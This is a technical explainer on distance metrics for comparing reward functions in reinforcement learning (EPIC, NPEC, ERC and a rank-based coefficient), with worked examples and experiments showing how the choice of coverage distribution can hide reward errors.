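# Distance metrics for reward functions and their dependence on a coverage distribution

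## Reward functions, policies and when two rewards are equivalent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each step. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour so that it collects as much reward as possible over time. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers, so it defines the task. This rule is easy to write down for a board game but not for most tasks that involve people, so engineers often fit a reward function to data instead, such as an expert's demonstrations or people's choices between pairs of behaviours.

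A learned reward function rarely matches the intended one exactly. A distance metric for reward functions measures how far apart the two are, computing a number directly from the functions without training an agent on either. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed EPIC, which they believed to be the first such method. EPIC removes certain harmless differences between the two rewards, then correlates them over a distribution of situations. Later metrics, including DARD and STARC, changed which differences to remove and how to measure the rest. All of these metrics compare rewards over some set or distribution of situations, and an agent trained on the learned reward may end up in situations that the comparison barely covered.

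### Policies, returns and regret

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the transition dynamics τ (the probability of each next state given a state and an action), a distribution over starting states, a reward function R and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ. R assigns a number to every transition (s, a, s'), where s is a state, a is the action taken in it and s' is the state that follows.

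Suppose a robot starts in a hall, H, with doors to three rooms, A, B and C. Action a takes it to A, action c takes it to C, and action b takes it to B with probability 0.8 and to C with probability 0.2. Once in a room, the robot stays there whatever action it takes. Its owner prefers A to B and B to C, so the true reward R is 10 for entering A, 5 for entering B, and 0 for entering C or for any later step in a room. The discount rate is 0.9.

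A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Here only the choice in the hall matters, so "policy a" can stand for any policy that takes action a there, and likewise for b and c. The return J(π) is the expected discounted sum of rewards that π collects:

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … ]

Policy a has a return of 10, policy b has a return of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4, and policy c has a return of 0. Regret is the true return lost by following one policy instead of a better one, so a robot that follows b instead of a has a regret of 6. Whether 6 is a lot depends on the units of reward, which are arbitrary, so *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) divides regret by the gap between the best and worst achievable returns. That gap is 10 here, so the normalized regret is 0.6.

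There is a second way to compute the return, and most of the theory of reward distances rests on it. Instead of adding up rewards step by step, one can first ask how often the policy makes each transition. The occupancy measure of π, written η, is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each transition:

η(s, a, s') = Σₜ γᵗ × P(the transition at time t is (s, a, s'))

Regrouping the terms of the return by transition, rather than by time, gives

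J(π) = Σ η(s, a, s') × R(s, a, s'), summed over all transitions.

This is the inner product of two lists of numbers, one that depends on the policy and the dynamics and one that depends only on the reward. For policy b the occupancy is 0.8 on entering B, 0.2 on entering C, 7.2 on staying in B and 1.8 on staying in C. These add up to 10, as they do for every policy, because the discounted number of steps is always 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying them by their rewards of 5, 0, 0 and 0 and adding the results gives 4 again. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) uses an equivalent form with one entry per state and action, with the expected reward over next states replacing R.

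The inner product also shows that a reward's values on transitions a policy never makes do not affect that policy's return, so two rewards that differ greatly on those transitions can still give the policy the same return.

### Changes that leave the ordering of policies intact

Many different reward functions rank policies identically. The simplest example is multiplying R by a positive constant, which multiplies every return by that constant. Under 100R, the returns of the three policies change from 10, 4 and 0 to 1,000, 400 and 0.

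Potential shaping is less obvious. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward of every transition. Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … the added terms are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The terms γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) and so on each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, and the sum after n steps is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). Φ is bounded because there are finitely many states, and γⁿ goes to zero, so the sum over an infinite trajectory is −Φ(s₀). The agent does not control its starting state, so shaping subtracts the same amount from every policy's expected return, namely the expected potential of the starting state.

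Individual shaped rewards can still be misleading. Suppose the hall has a potential of 2, room C has a potential of 20 and the other rooms have 0. Entering A now gives a reward of 10 − 2 = 8, entering B gives 3, and entering C gives 0.9 × 20 − 2 = 16, which makes C look like the best choice. But each step spent in C now gives −2, and these rewards have a discounted total of −18, so policy c has a return of −2. Policies a and b have returns of 8 and 2. Shaping has lowered all three returns by 2, the potential of the hall, so the order of the policies is unchanged.

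The cancellation requires the trajectory to continue. If the episode stopped when the robot entered a room, the robot would gain the 16 but never lose the 18, and policy c would rank first. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives the standard remedy for episodes of finite length, setting the potential of every terminal state to zero. In the infinite case, adding a constant k to every reward needs no separate treatment because it is equivalent to shaping with a potential of k/(γ − 1) in every state.

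Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced potential shaping and showed that it keeps optimal policies optimal. They also showed that any other term added to a reward can make a suboptimal policy look optimal under the new reward in some MDP, unless one assumes more about the MDP.

One such assumption is that the dynamics are known and fixed, and it admits a further kind of change. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, named it S'-redistribution: changing rewards across next states while keeping their expected value under τ for each state and action. In symbols, R₁ and R₂ differ by S'-redistribution if, for every s and a,

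Σ τ(s' | s, a) × R₁(s, a, s') = Σ τ(s' | s, a) × R₂(s, a, s'), summed over next states s'.

Action b, for example, leads to B with probability 0.8, for a reward of 5, and to C with probability 0.2, for a reward of 0, so its expected reward is 4. A reward function that gives 0 when b leads to B and 20 when b leads to C has the same expected value, so policy b keeps its return of 4, even though the reward now comes from reaching the room the owner does not want. Transitions that τ rules out have probability zero, so their rewards can take any value. Since τ rules out arriving in C after action a, a reward of one million for that transition would not change the return of any policy.

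The equivalence holds only for the τ used in the redistribution. If the door were fixed so that b always led to B, the true reward for b would be 5 and the redistributed reward would be 0. Scaling and shaping do not depend on τ in this way. When a reward depends only on the state and the action, S'-redistribution alone has nothing to redistribute, because the reward is the same for all next states.

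### The policy-ordering theorem

Skalse and Abate proved that, in a given environment, two reward functions induce the same ordering of policies if and only if positive scaling, potential shaping and S'-redistribution, applied in any order, can turn the first into the second. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state.

The "if" direction follows from the arguments above. For the converse, suppose two rewards order all policies alike, so that J₁ is an increasing function of J₂. Both returns are linear in the occupancy measure, and the occupancy measures of policies that give every action some probability form an open region of a flat space, with no gaps. The increasing function must therefore have the form J₁ = mJ₂ + k with m positive. Scaling R₂ by m multiplies its return by m, and then shaping it with a potential of −k on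 the starting states and zero elsewhere adds k.

The remaining case is two rewards that give every policy exactly the same return, which Skalse and Abate handle by counting dimensions. The robot's world has four states and three actions, so there are twelve expected rewards, one for each state and action. The occupancy measures span nine dimensions, which leaves three independent ways to change the expected rewards without changing any return. A potential that is zero in the hall has three free values, one for each room, and these account for all three ways. Any other difference between the two rewards leaves the expected rewards unchanged, so it is S'-redistribution by definition.

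The ordering stays the same when the agent's starting point changes, but it can change with τ or γ. Agreement on the whole ordering is also a much stronger condition than agreement on the best policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues favor the stronger condition for a practical reason. Reinforcement learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy, so the ranking of the other policies matters too.

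### Why plain L2 distance fails

The obvious way to compare two reward functions is to treat each as a list of numbers and take the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. The table gives these distances for the robot, counting each possible transition once. The last row is a learned reward that swaps the values of B and C, giving 10 for entering A, 5 for entering C and 0 for entering B.

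| Reward function | Return of policy a | Return of policy b | Return of policy c | L2 distance from R | Same ordering as R? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R (true reward) | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 100R | 1,000 | 400 | 0 | 1,107 | yes |
| R with shaping | 8 | 2 | −2 | 23.1 | yes |
| R with S'-redistribution | 10 | 4 | 0 | 20.6 | yes |
| Learned reward, B and C swapped | 10 | 1 | 5 | 8.7 | no |

The only reward that misorders the policies is also the closest to R. *STARC*, by Skalse and colleagues, gives a more extreme example of the same problem. For any reward R that does not treat all policies alike, εR and −εR order policies in opposite ways, yet the L2 distance between them goes to zero as ε does. In the robot example with ε = 0.001, εR and −εR are 0.022 apart, while R and 100R, which order policies the same way, are more than a thousand apart.

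Because returns are inner products, a small L2 distance between two rewards guarantees that every policy has nearly the same return under both, in absolute terms. This guarantee is of little use when the rewards themselves are tiny. Dividing each reward by its own L2 norm would fix this problem and put R and 100R at distance zero, but it would not remove the effect of shaping. After the division, the shaped reward is still 1.14 from R, while the faulty one is only 0.73 from R.

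Equivalent rewards can also be close together. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a short proof that every neighbourhood of a reward function contains infinitely many shaped versions of it with identical policy rankings. Equivalent rewards therefore lie at every distance from R, so a usable metric has to discount differences that don't affect how policies are ranked.

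### Why training a policy and watching it fails

Most researchers have avoided the problem by training a policy on the learned reward, running it, and seeing whether it behaves well, which Gleave and colleagues call the rollout method. This tests what people care about, but it is resource-intensive and can make a good reward look bad or a bad one look good.

A rollout test produces a false negative when the learned reward is right but training fails, so a poor result could come from either the reward or the optimiser. Equivalent rewards can also differ in how easy they are to learn from. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) cites a finding by Müller and Kudenko that adding a constant to the potential affects learning, even though it doesn't change the optimal policy. Two rewards that the ordering theorem places in the same class can therefore give different results in a rollout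 test.

False positives are more worrying. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers A to B to C and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B, which is the faulty reward in the table. A robot trained on it goes to A, so its regret is zero and watching it in this building won't reveal the mistake. If someone locks the door to A, action a leaves the robot in the hall with no reward. A policy optimised for the learned reward then takes action c, for a true return of 0, when action b would have earned 4. Since 0 is also the worst return available, the robot's regret is as large as it can be.

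Some researchers also run the test in a second environment, which helps, but it would have caught this fault only if that environment happened to close off A. Comparing the reward functions directly reveals the swap between B and C, provided the comparison includes transitions into them.

Direct comparison requires a second reward. In a benchmark the true reward is available, and the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distance metrics for that case because they avoid policy training. Elsewhere the true reward is usually unavailable, but Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances among several learned rewards and looking for clusters. They reason that methods which independently arrive at similar rewards are more likely to be right. This seems to be weaker evidence, since methods trained on similar data can share a mistake.

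### Pseudometrics and the coverage distribution

A distance d between reward functions should satisfy d(R, R) = 0 for every R, symmetry, d(R₁, R₂) = d(R₂, R₁), and the triangle inequality, d(R₁, R₃) ≤ d(R₁, R₂) + d(R₂, R₃). A non-negative function with these properties is a pseudometric. A metric must also give any two different objects a positive distance. That requirement is wrong here because R and 100R are different functions but should have distance zero.

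If querying the true reward is resource-intensive, one can build a single proxy within distance ε of it and compare every new learned reward with that proxy instead. By the triangle inequality, a learned reward's distance to the true reward exceeds its distance to the proxy by at most ε.

These conditions are so easy to meet that even a function that returns zero for every pair of rewards is a pseudometric. To be useful, a pseudometric must also be linked to regret, so that a small distance limits how much true return an agent can lose by optimising one reward in place of the other.

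A distance between rewards also needs a coverage distribution, D, which is the distribution over transitions on which the two rewards are compared. If D contained only the robot's transitions into room A and its later steps there, the true reward and the faulty one would agree on every transition in D, and any distance computed from those values alone would be zero.

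## EPIC: removing shaping and correlating rewards over a distribution

EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) has two steps. The first, canonicalisation, replaces each reward function with a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping. The second correlates the two representatives over the coverage distribution D. Correlation is unaffected by scale, so rewards that differ only by scaling and shaping have distance zero. EPIC does not remove S'-redistribution, because that would require the dynamics τ. Gleave and colleagues kept τ out of the calculation so that the distance would not depend on the training environment's dynamics.

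### The canonical form

To canonicalise a reward R, one first chooses a distribution over states, D_S, and a distribution over actions, D_A. Let S and S' be two states drawn independently from D_S, and let A be an action drawn from D_A. The canonical form of R is

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[ γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S') ]

A shorthand makes this easier to read. Write m(x) for the average reward for leaving state x, which is E[R(x, A, S')], and m̄ for the average of m(x) over D_S. Then

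C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γm̄

The first term is the original reward. The next two are potential shaping, with m as the potential. The last is a constant, and subtracting a constant is also a form of shaping. So C(R) is a shaped version of R and ranks policies exactly as R does.

Now suppose someone has already shaped R with a potential Φ, giving R' = R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s). Write Φ̄ for the average potential over D_S. The average reward for leaving x becomes m(x) + γΦ̄ − Φ(x), so each term of the canonical form picks up something extra:

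- the reward itself gains γΦ(s') − Φ(s)
- γm(s') gains γ²Φ̄ − γΦ(s')
- −m(s) gains −γΦ̄ + Φ(s)
- −γm̄ gains −γ²Φ̄ + γΦ̄

These add up to zero, so C(R') = C(R). The proof works for any D_S and D_A, but it requires S and S' to have the same distribution. Otherwise, the averages of Φ in the last line would differ, leaving a constant.

### The Pearson distance

Shaping is now gone, but scale is not, because C(100R) is 100 times C(R). EPIC removes scale by measuring the Pearson distance between the two canonical rewards:

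EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation between C(R₁)(S, A, S') and C(R₂)(S, A, S') when the whole transition (S, A, S') is sampled from D. To compute it, we subtract each quantity's mean, divide by its standard deviation, and average the product of the two results. Subtracting the mean removes any added constant, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any positive scale factor, so neither changes ρ.

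The EPIC distance is 0 when the two canonical rewards have a correlation of 1, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated, and 1 when their correlation is −1. The distance between εR and −εR is therefore 1 for every positive ε, whereas their L2 distance approaches 0 as ε shrinks. If either canonical reward is constant over D, the correlation is undefined because it requires dividing by that reward's standard deviation, which is 0.

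The Pearson distance also equals half the root-mean-square difference between the two standardised quantities. Because this is a Euclidean distance, it obeys the triangle inequality and EPIC is a pseudometric.

### A two-room example

Suppose a robot is always in a kitchen, K, or an office, O, and at each step it either stays or switches rooms. The discount rate is 0.9, D_S gives each room probability ½, and D gives each of the four possible moves probability ¼. Consider three rewards, none of which depends on the action, so D_A plays no part:

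- The arrival reward pays 1 for every step that ends in the office.
- The departure reward pays 1 for every step that begins in the office.
- The entry reward pays 1 only for moving from the kitchen to the office.

For the entry reward, the average over transitions that start in the kitchen is 0.5, the average over those that start in the office is 0, and m̄ is 0.25. The canonical reward for staying in the kitchen is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.25 = −0.275. The same formula gives the other canonical rewards.

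| Move | Arrival | Canonical | Departure | Canonical | Entry | Canonical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K to K | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.45 | 0 | −0.275 |
| K to O | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.275 |
| O to K | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.45 | 0 | 0.225 |
| O to O | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.225 |

The canonical departure reward is 0.9 times the canonical arrival reward on every move, so their correlation is 1 and their EPIC distance is 0. This is correct because shaping the departure reward with a potential of 1 in the office turns it into 0.9 times the arrival reward.

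For the arrival and entry rewards, the average product of the canonical values is (0.1375 + 0.1375 − 0.1125 − 0.1125)/4 = 0.0125. Both columns have a mean of zero, and their standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.251, so the correlation is 0.0125/(0.5 × 0.251), or about 0.10. The EPIC distance is √(0.90/2), or 0.67.

Without canonicalisation, the ranking would be reversed. The raw arrival and departure rewards are uncorrelated, which puts them at a Pearson distance of 0.71, while the raw arrival and entry rewards are only 0.46 apart. But the entry reward is the one that leads to different behaviour. A robot trained on it keeps moving between the rooms to collect the reward for entering. Starting from the kitchen, it gets 5.26 under the arrival reward, whereas it would get 10 by going to the office and staying there.

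### Three distributions, and rewards for impossible transitions

EPIC uses three distributions. D determines how much each transition counts in the correlation, while D_S and D_A determine which rewards enter the averages in the canonical form. In most of their experiments, Gleave and colleagues set D_S and D_A to the frequencies of states and actions in D.

Even then, the canonical form depends on rewards for transitions that D does not contain, because S' is drawn independently of the preceding state and action. The robot from the previous section has four states (the hall and three rooms) and three actions, which gives 48 triples (s, a, s'), but the dynamics allow only 13 of them. If D_S and D_A are uniform, the averages weight the rewards for all 48 triples equally, including the reward for jumping straight from room A to room C.

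Gleave and colleagues regard this as an advantage because a transition that is impossible in training may become possible when the agent is deployed elsewhere. The drawback is that a learned reward may never have been fitted to such transitions, a complaint that led to DARD.

How much can one such reward matter? Gleave and colleagues derived an exact answer. Change the reward of a single transition (x, u, x') by λ. The largest resulting change in the shaping that canonicalisation adds, over all transitions, is

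|λ| × (1 + γD_S(x)) × D_A(u) × D_S(x')

The change moves m(x) by λ × D_A(u) × D_S(x') and m̄ by D_S(x) times that amount. Both terms enter the canonical form with a minus sign, so their effects add up on transitions from x to another state.

The earlier reward of one million for arriving in room C after action a affects no policy's return, but with uniform D_S and D_A it changes the canonical reward of every move from the hall to a room by 1,000,000 × (1 + 0.9 × ¼) × ⅓ × ¼, or about 102,000. The genuine rewards in that world range from 0 to 10, so the correlation would mostly reflect a reward that does not affect behaviour.

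Gleave and colleagues recommend broad distributions for D_S and D_A because of this formula. The more thinly the probability is spread, the less any single transition can change the result. This protects against one bad value, but it does not help if the learned reward is wrong on most of the impossible transitions, which are 35 of the 48 transitions in the robot's world.

Larger environments have too many transitions to list, so EPIC's averages have to come from samples. Gleave and colleagues drew 32,768 transitions from D and 32,768 state-action pairs from D_S and D_A, then averaged over the whole second batch for each transition in the first. This takes about a billion evaluations of each reward function but only 65,536 steps of environment data. A reduced version with 4,096 samples in each batch made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds on a simple control task, with 95% confidence intervals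 no wider than about 0.023. They estimated that training policies on the same rewards would have taken more than four hours.

### Path and Cliff

Gleave and colleagues also computed EPIC exactly for several rewards on a three-by-three grid. They used uniform distributions for D_S and D_A, and made D uniform over state-action pairs, with the next state determined by the grid's deterministic moves.

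The Sparse and Dense rewards look quite different as heatmaps, but the distance between them is 0 because Dense is a scaled and shaped version of Sparse. The Path and Cliff rewards are 0.27 apart, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85.

When every move goes where the agent intends, the Path and Cliff rewards have the same optimal policy. Under Cliff, an agent following that policy walks along the middle row, beside a cliff with a reward of −4. It never steps off the edge, so it never receives the −4, and someone watching agents trained on the two rewards could conclude that the rewards are equivalent.

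On a slippery grid, an agent in the middle row sometimes falls regardless of the action it chooses. If slipping is likely enough, the best policy for Cliff is to walk along the top row, accepting a penalty of −1 to stay away from the edge. The optimal policies for Path and Cliff then differ.

The EPIC distance is above zero because D includes every action in every state, even deliberate steps off the edge that no optimal agent would take. The calculation does not model slipping. Gleave and colleagues note that if D and D_S both gave a state zero probability, its reward would not affect the distance.

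### When the distributions do not match

The original definition lets D, D_S and D_A be chosen separately. Skalse and colleagues, including Gleave, object that this breaks some of EPIC's theoretical results. The result they identify is that the EPIC distance equals half the L2 distance between the two canonical rewards after each is divided by its L2 norm, with D weighting both the norms and the distance.

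Unlike an L2 distance, a correlation subtracts the mean of each quantity. This is the only difference between the two calculations, so they agree if the means are already zero. The term −γm̄ makes the means zero when D draws the state, action and next state independently from D_S, D_A and D_S, respectively. Under any other D, the means need not be zero.

The results can differ widely in the two-room example. Suppose the data come from a robot that switches rooms at every step, so that D gives probability ½ to each of the two switching moves. Both rooms still occur equally often, so D_S and the canonical values in the table don't change. The arrival reward has canonical values of 0.5 for K to O and −0.5 for O to K, and the entry reward has 0.275 and 0.225. Both rewards are higher for K to O, and two points always lie on a line, so the correlation is 1. The EPIC distance is therefore 0, while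 half the normalised L2 distance is 0.67.

The proof of EPIC's regret bound starts from the identity, so as written it covers only a D that draws the state, action and next state independently. Data from a policy running in an environment almost never meet this condition, since the next state depends on the state and the action. Most of the experiments by Gleave and colleagues used such data, and the D in their grid example doesn't meet the condition either. A similar bound may well hold in those cases, but it needs a different proof. The proofs that EPIC is a pseudometric and that it ignores scaling and shaping do not use the identity, so they hold for any choice of the three distributions.

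Skalse and colleagues describe a simple correction for their own metrics, which is to subtract from each canonical reward its mean under D. This would also restore the identity here. In the switching example, both calculations would then give 0. But 0 would still be a poor answer, because the arrival and entry rewards differ for staying in the office, and this D contains no such move.

### Two baselines

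Gleave and colleagues had no established method to compare EPIC against, so they built two alternatives. One of them, Episode Return Correlation (ERC), skips canonicalisation. It computes the return of each episode in a set under both rewards, then takes the Pearson distance between the two lists of returns. This is appealing because an agent maximises returns.

Shaping lowers an infinite episode's return by the potential of its starting state. If every episode starts in the same state, shaping lowers every return by the same amount, so the correlation doesn't change. For finite episodes, this also requires that every episode end in the same state. If starting states vary, shaping can change ERC to almost any value.

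Suppose, for example, that half the episodes begin in each of two states, and that the returns under two rewards each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated with each other and with the starting state. The ERC distance between the rewards is 0.71. Shaping doesn't change how either reward ranks policies, but it can change this distance. If both rewards are shaped with a potential of 10 on one of the starting states, half the returns fall by 10 under both rewards, the correlation rises to 25/26, and the distance drops to 0.14. If the potential on that state is 10 for one reward and −10 for the other, the distance rises to 0.99.

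Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC) searches all the scaled and shaped versions of the first reward for the one closest to the second, using an L2-style distance averaged over D. Only the first reward can vary, because if both could, scaling them towards zero would shrink the distance between any two rewards towards zero. NPEC then divides the minimum distance by the distance from the second reward to the nearest reward that consists only of shaping, which removes the effect of the second reward's scale.

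NPEC treats the two rewards differently, which makes it asymmetric, so it is not a pseudometric. Gleave and colleagues prove this using an example with no discounting and two states, each leading only back to itself, so shaping has no effect. One reward is 0 in the first state and 2 in the second, and the other is 1 in both. Distance is the average absolute difference between the rewards. The best scaling of the first reward halves it to 0 and 1, which is ½ away from the second. Every scaling of the second reward is at least 1 away from the first. Both normalising distances are 1, so NPEC is ½ from the first reward to the second and 1 from the second to the first.

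NPEC is hard to estimate accurately outside small environments because the search for the best potential requires training a neural network to represent it, and training may not find the best one. In two simulated robot tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, the estimates often exceeded NPEC's theoretical maximum of 1.

EPIC, ERC and NPEC were all tested in PointMass, a task in which an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the origin. For one pair of equivalent rewards, the estimated distance was below 0.001 with EPIC, 0.56 with ERC and 0.58 with NPEC. The ERC error came from random starting positions, and the NPEC error came from the search.

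ERC captured one similarity that EPIC missed. In Hopper, EPIC put every running reward about 0.71 from every backflipping reward, as if they were unrelated, whereas ERC gave smaller distances when both rewards favoured the same direction of travel. ERC is also easy to implement, and Gleave and colleagues think it could be useful in some settings, though not on its own.

### Comparing rankings instead of rewards

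EPIC, ERC and NPEC all need a second reward function to compare against. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which can use a person's judgement instead. It compares two rankings of the same set of trajectories, or of probability distributions over trajectories, such as the one a policy produces. A person provides one ranking, and the other is based on expected return under the reward function. The coefficient can also compare two reward functions, using a ranking based on each.

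The coefficient is a standard rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the first ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the second. The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the coefficient with a self-driving car. A successful trip has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50. A fourth option succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, so its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. This is higher than the return for staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs of options and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

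Positive scaling has no effect because only the order of the returns matters. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, with infinite trajectories, the coefficient is unaffected by every possible shaping if and only if the two items in each compared pair have the same distribution of starting states, a condition much like ERC's. Two policies started from the same distribution meet this condition, but two individual trajectories meet it only if they begin in the same state.

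A study of 11 reinforcement learning practitioners tested whether the coefficient helps people choose reward functions. The participants chose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid task in which an agent must find food and water. They picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficients. The "expert" ranking behind those coefficients came from the task's own performance measure, which was also used to judge the policies. So the study seems to show that practitioners make good use of a reliable score, but it provides less evidence about whether a real expert's ranking would produce one.

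Like EPIC, the coefficient depends on what goes into the comparison. Muslimani and colleagues warn that trajectories from a narrow region can hide misalignment elsewhere, and they recommend a set with qualitatively different behaviours. In the driving example, the crash penalty is too small. It would have to be below −90 for the gamble to rank below staying parked. If the set contained only the successful trip, the parked car and the crash, the two rankings would be identical and the coefficient would be 1.

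## How the choice of distribution changes the measured distance

EPIC, NPEC and ERC all compare rewards over a coverage distribution D, which the user must choose. To see how much this choice matters, Gleave and colleagues measured the same rewards under several distributions in 2020. They also trained policies on each reward to check whether small distances went with good performance. Later work has tested several of their conclusions.

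### The PointMaze experiment

PointMaze is a simulated maze in which a point mass must get around a wall to reach a goal. The task comes from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), which also includes a second version with the wall moved. The way around the wall is on the left in the training maze and on the right in the altered one, so a policy that has only learned the left route runs into the wall in the altered maze.

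Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards from synthetic data generated using the true reward. One is a regression model fitted to the true reward's values, and another is a preference model fitted to choices between pairs of short trajectories. The other two come from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns from an expert's demonstrations. AIRL trains a policy, the generator, to imitate the expert, and a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the generator's behavior from the expert's. The reward comes from the discriminator. It depends only on the state in the state-only version, and on both the state and the action in the state-action version.

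The three coverage distributions came from running three policies in the training maze. One policy acted at random, and another was an expert trained on the true reward. The third, a mixture, switched between the two with probability 0.05 at each step, so it followed each for about 20 steps at a time. The table gives each reward's distance from the true reward, multiplied by 1,000, so EPIC's maximum is 1,000.

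| Metric and distribution | True reward | Regression | Preferences | AIRL, state-only | AIRL, state-action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, random | 0.06 | 35.8 | 68.7 | 572 | 776 |
| EPIC, expert | 0.05 | 33.7 | 100 | 520 | 930 |
| EPIC, mixture | 0.04 | 26.1 | 56.8 | 404 | 894 |
| NPEC, random | 0.04 | 1.42 | 8.51 | 817 | 1,067 |
| NPEC, expert | 3.17 | 38.9 | 1,333 | 2,706 | 2,040 |
| NPEC, mixture | 0.01 | 0.35 | 9.74 | 488 | 1,039 |
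| ERC, random | 0.00 | 9.99 | 24.9 | 549 | 803 |
| ERC, expert | 0.00 | 90.7 | 360 | 523 | 722 |
| ERC, mixture | 0.00 | 2.43 | 19.6 | 240 | 964 |

The next table gives the average true return of policies trained from scratch on each reward, along with the returns of the AIRL generators. Values closer to zero are better.

| Reward | Generator, training maze | New policy, training maze | New policy, altered maze |
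|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The two rewards with small distances produced good policies in both mazes, and the two with large distances produced bad ones, even though the distances came only from the training maze. Distance from the true reward also tracked regret closely while the reward models were still training.

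The distances don't predict finer differences in policy performance, though. By EPIC, the preference model is two to three times as far from the true reward as the regression model, yet policies trained on the preference model did better in the altered maze. They also did better than policies trained on the true reward, with non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals. No reward can be more accurate than the true one, so their advantage over those policies must come from policy training.

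### How stable the distances were

Gleave and colleagues concluded that EPIC is robust to the choice of D. Each learned reward's EPIC distance varied by less than a factor of two across the three distributions, and the ranking of the four rewards never changed. NPEC was much less stable. By NPEC, the state-only AIRL reward was 96 times as far from the true reward as the preference model under the random policy, but only twice as far under the expert. This ratio fell from 22 to about 1.5 for ERC and stayed between 5 and 8 for EPIC.

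ERC also kept the same order under all three distributions, so the ranking is weaker evidence for EPIC than it looks. NPEC reversed the order of the two AIRL rewards under the expert distribution, but its confidence intervals there are so wide that the reversal may be noise. EPIC's main advantage in this comparison is therefore that its values were stable.

A large EPIC distance can also easily stay within a factor of two, because it cannot rise above 1,000. The state-action AIRL reward was already at 776 under the random policy. Its move from 776 to 930 corresponds to a substantial drop in correlation, from about −0.20 to −0.73. The evidence is better for the regression and preference models. Their distances could have grown much more, and their correlation with the true reward stayed at about 0.98 or higher.

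However, Gleave and colleagues drew the training data for those two models from coverage distributions of the same kind, so the comparison mostly tested the models on transitions like those they had learned from. It shows that EPIC gives a stable measure of the errors that remain after such training, but not that it would detect an error on transitions that are rare in the data.

### Mirage

To test that case, Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage by hand. It equals the true reward except near one "mirage" state, where it is higher than the true reward at the goal. The table shows Mirage's distance from the true reward, again multiplied by 1,000.

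| Metric | Random policy | Expert policy | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 |
| NPEC | 0.68 | 6.30 | 597 |
| ERC | 35.3 | below 0.01 | 166 |

Under the expert's distribution, Mirage's EPIC distance is 0.05, the same as the true reward's estimated distance from itself. Under the random policy it is 17.0, which makes Mirage look better than the regression model, the best of the learned rewards. But policies trained on Mirage had returns of −30.4 in the training maze and −29.1 in the altered one, about as bad as the returns of policies trained on the worst AIRL reward.

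A simplified calculation shows how such a serious fault can produce such a small distance. Leave canonicalisation aside, and suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 over D. A faulty reward adds 10 on a small set of transitions, where the true reward takes its average value, and matches the true reward everywhere else. If D gives that set probability p, the correlation between the two rewards is

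ρ = 1 / √(1 + 100p(1 − p))

When p is 1 in 100, the Pearson distance is 0.38. It falls to 0.050 when p is 1 in 10,000 and to 0.016 when p is 1 in 100,000. The fault is the same size in all three cases, and a policy that reaches the faulty transitions collects the same extra reward.

Sampling also makes the estimated distance unreliable when faulty transitions are rare. When p is 1 in 100,000, a batch of 32,768 transitions, the size used for EPIC in PointMaze, has about a 72% chance of containing no faulty transitions. If it has none, the estimated distance is exactly zero, while a single one would raise it to about 0.028. The real estimate for Mirage under the random policy was similarly uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.49 to 35.2 on the table's scale.

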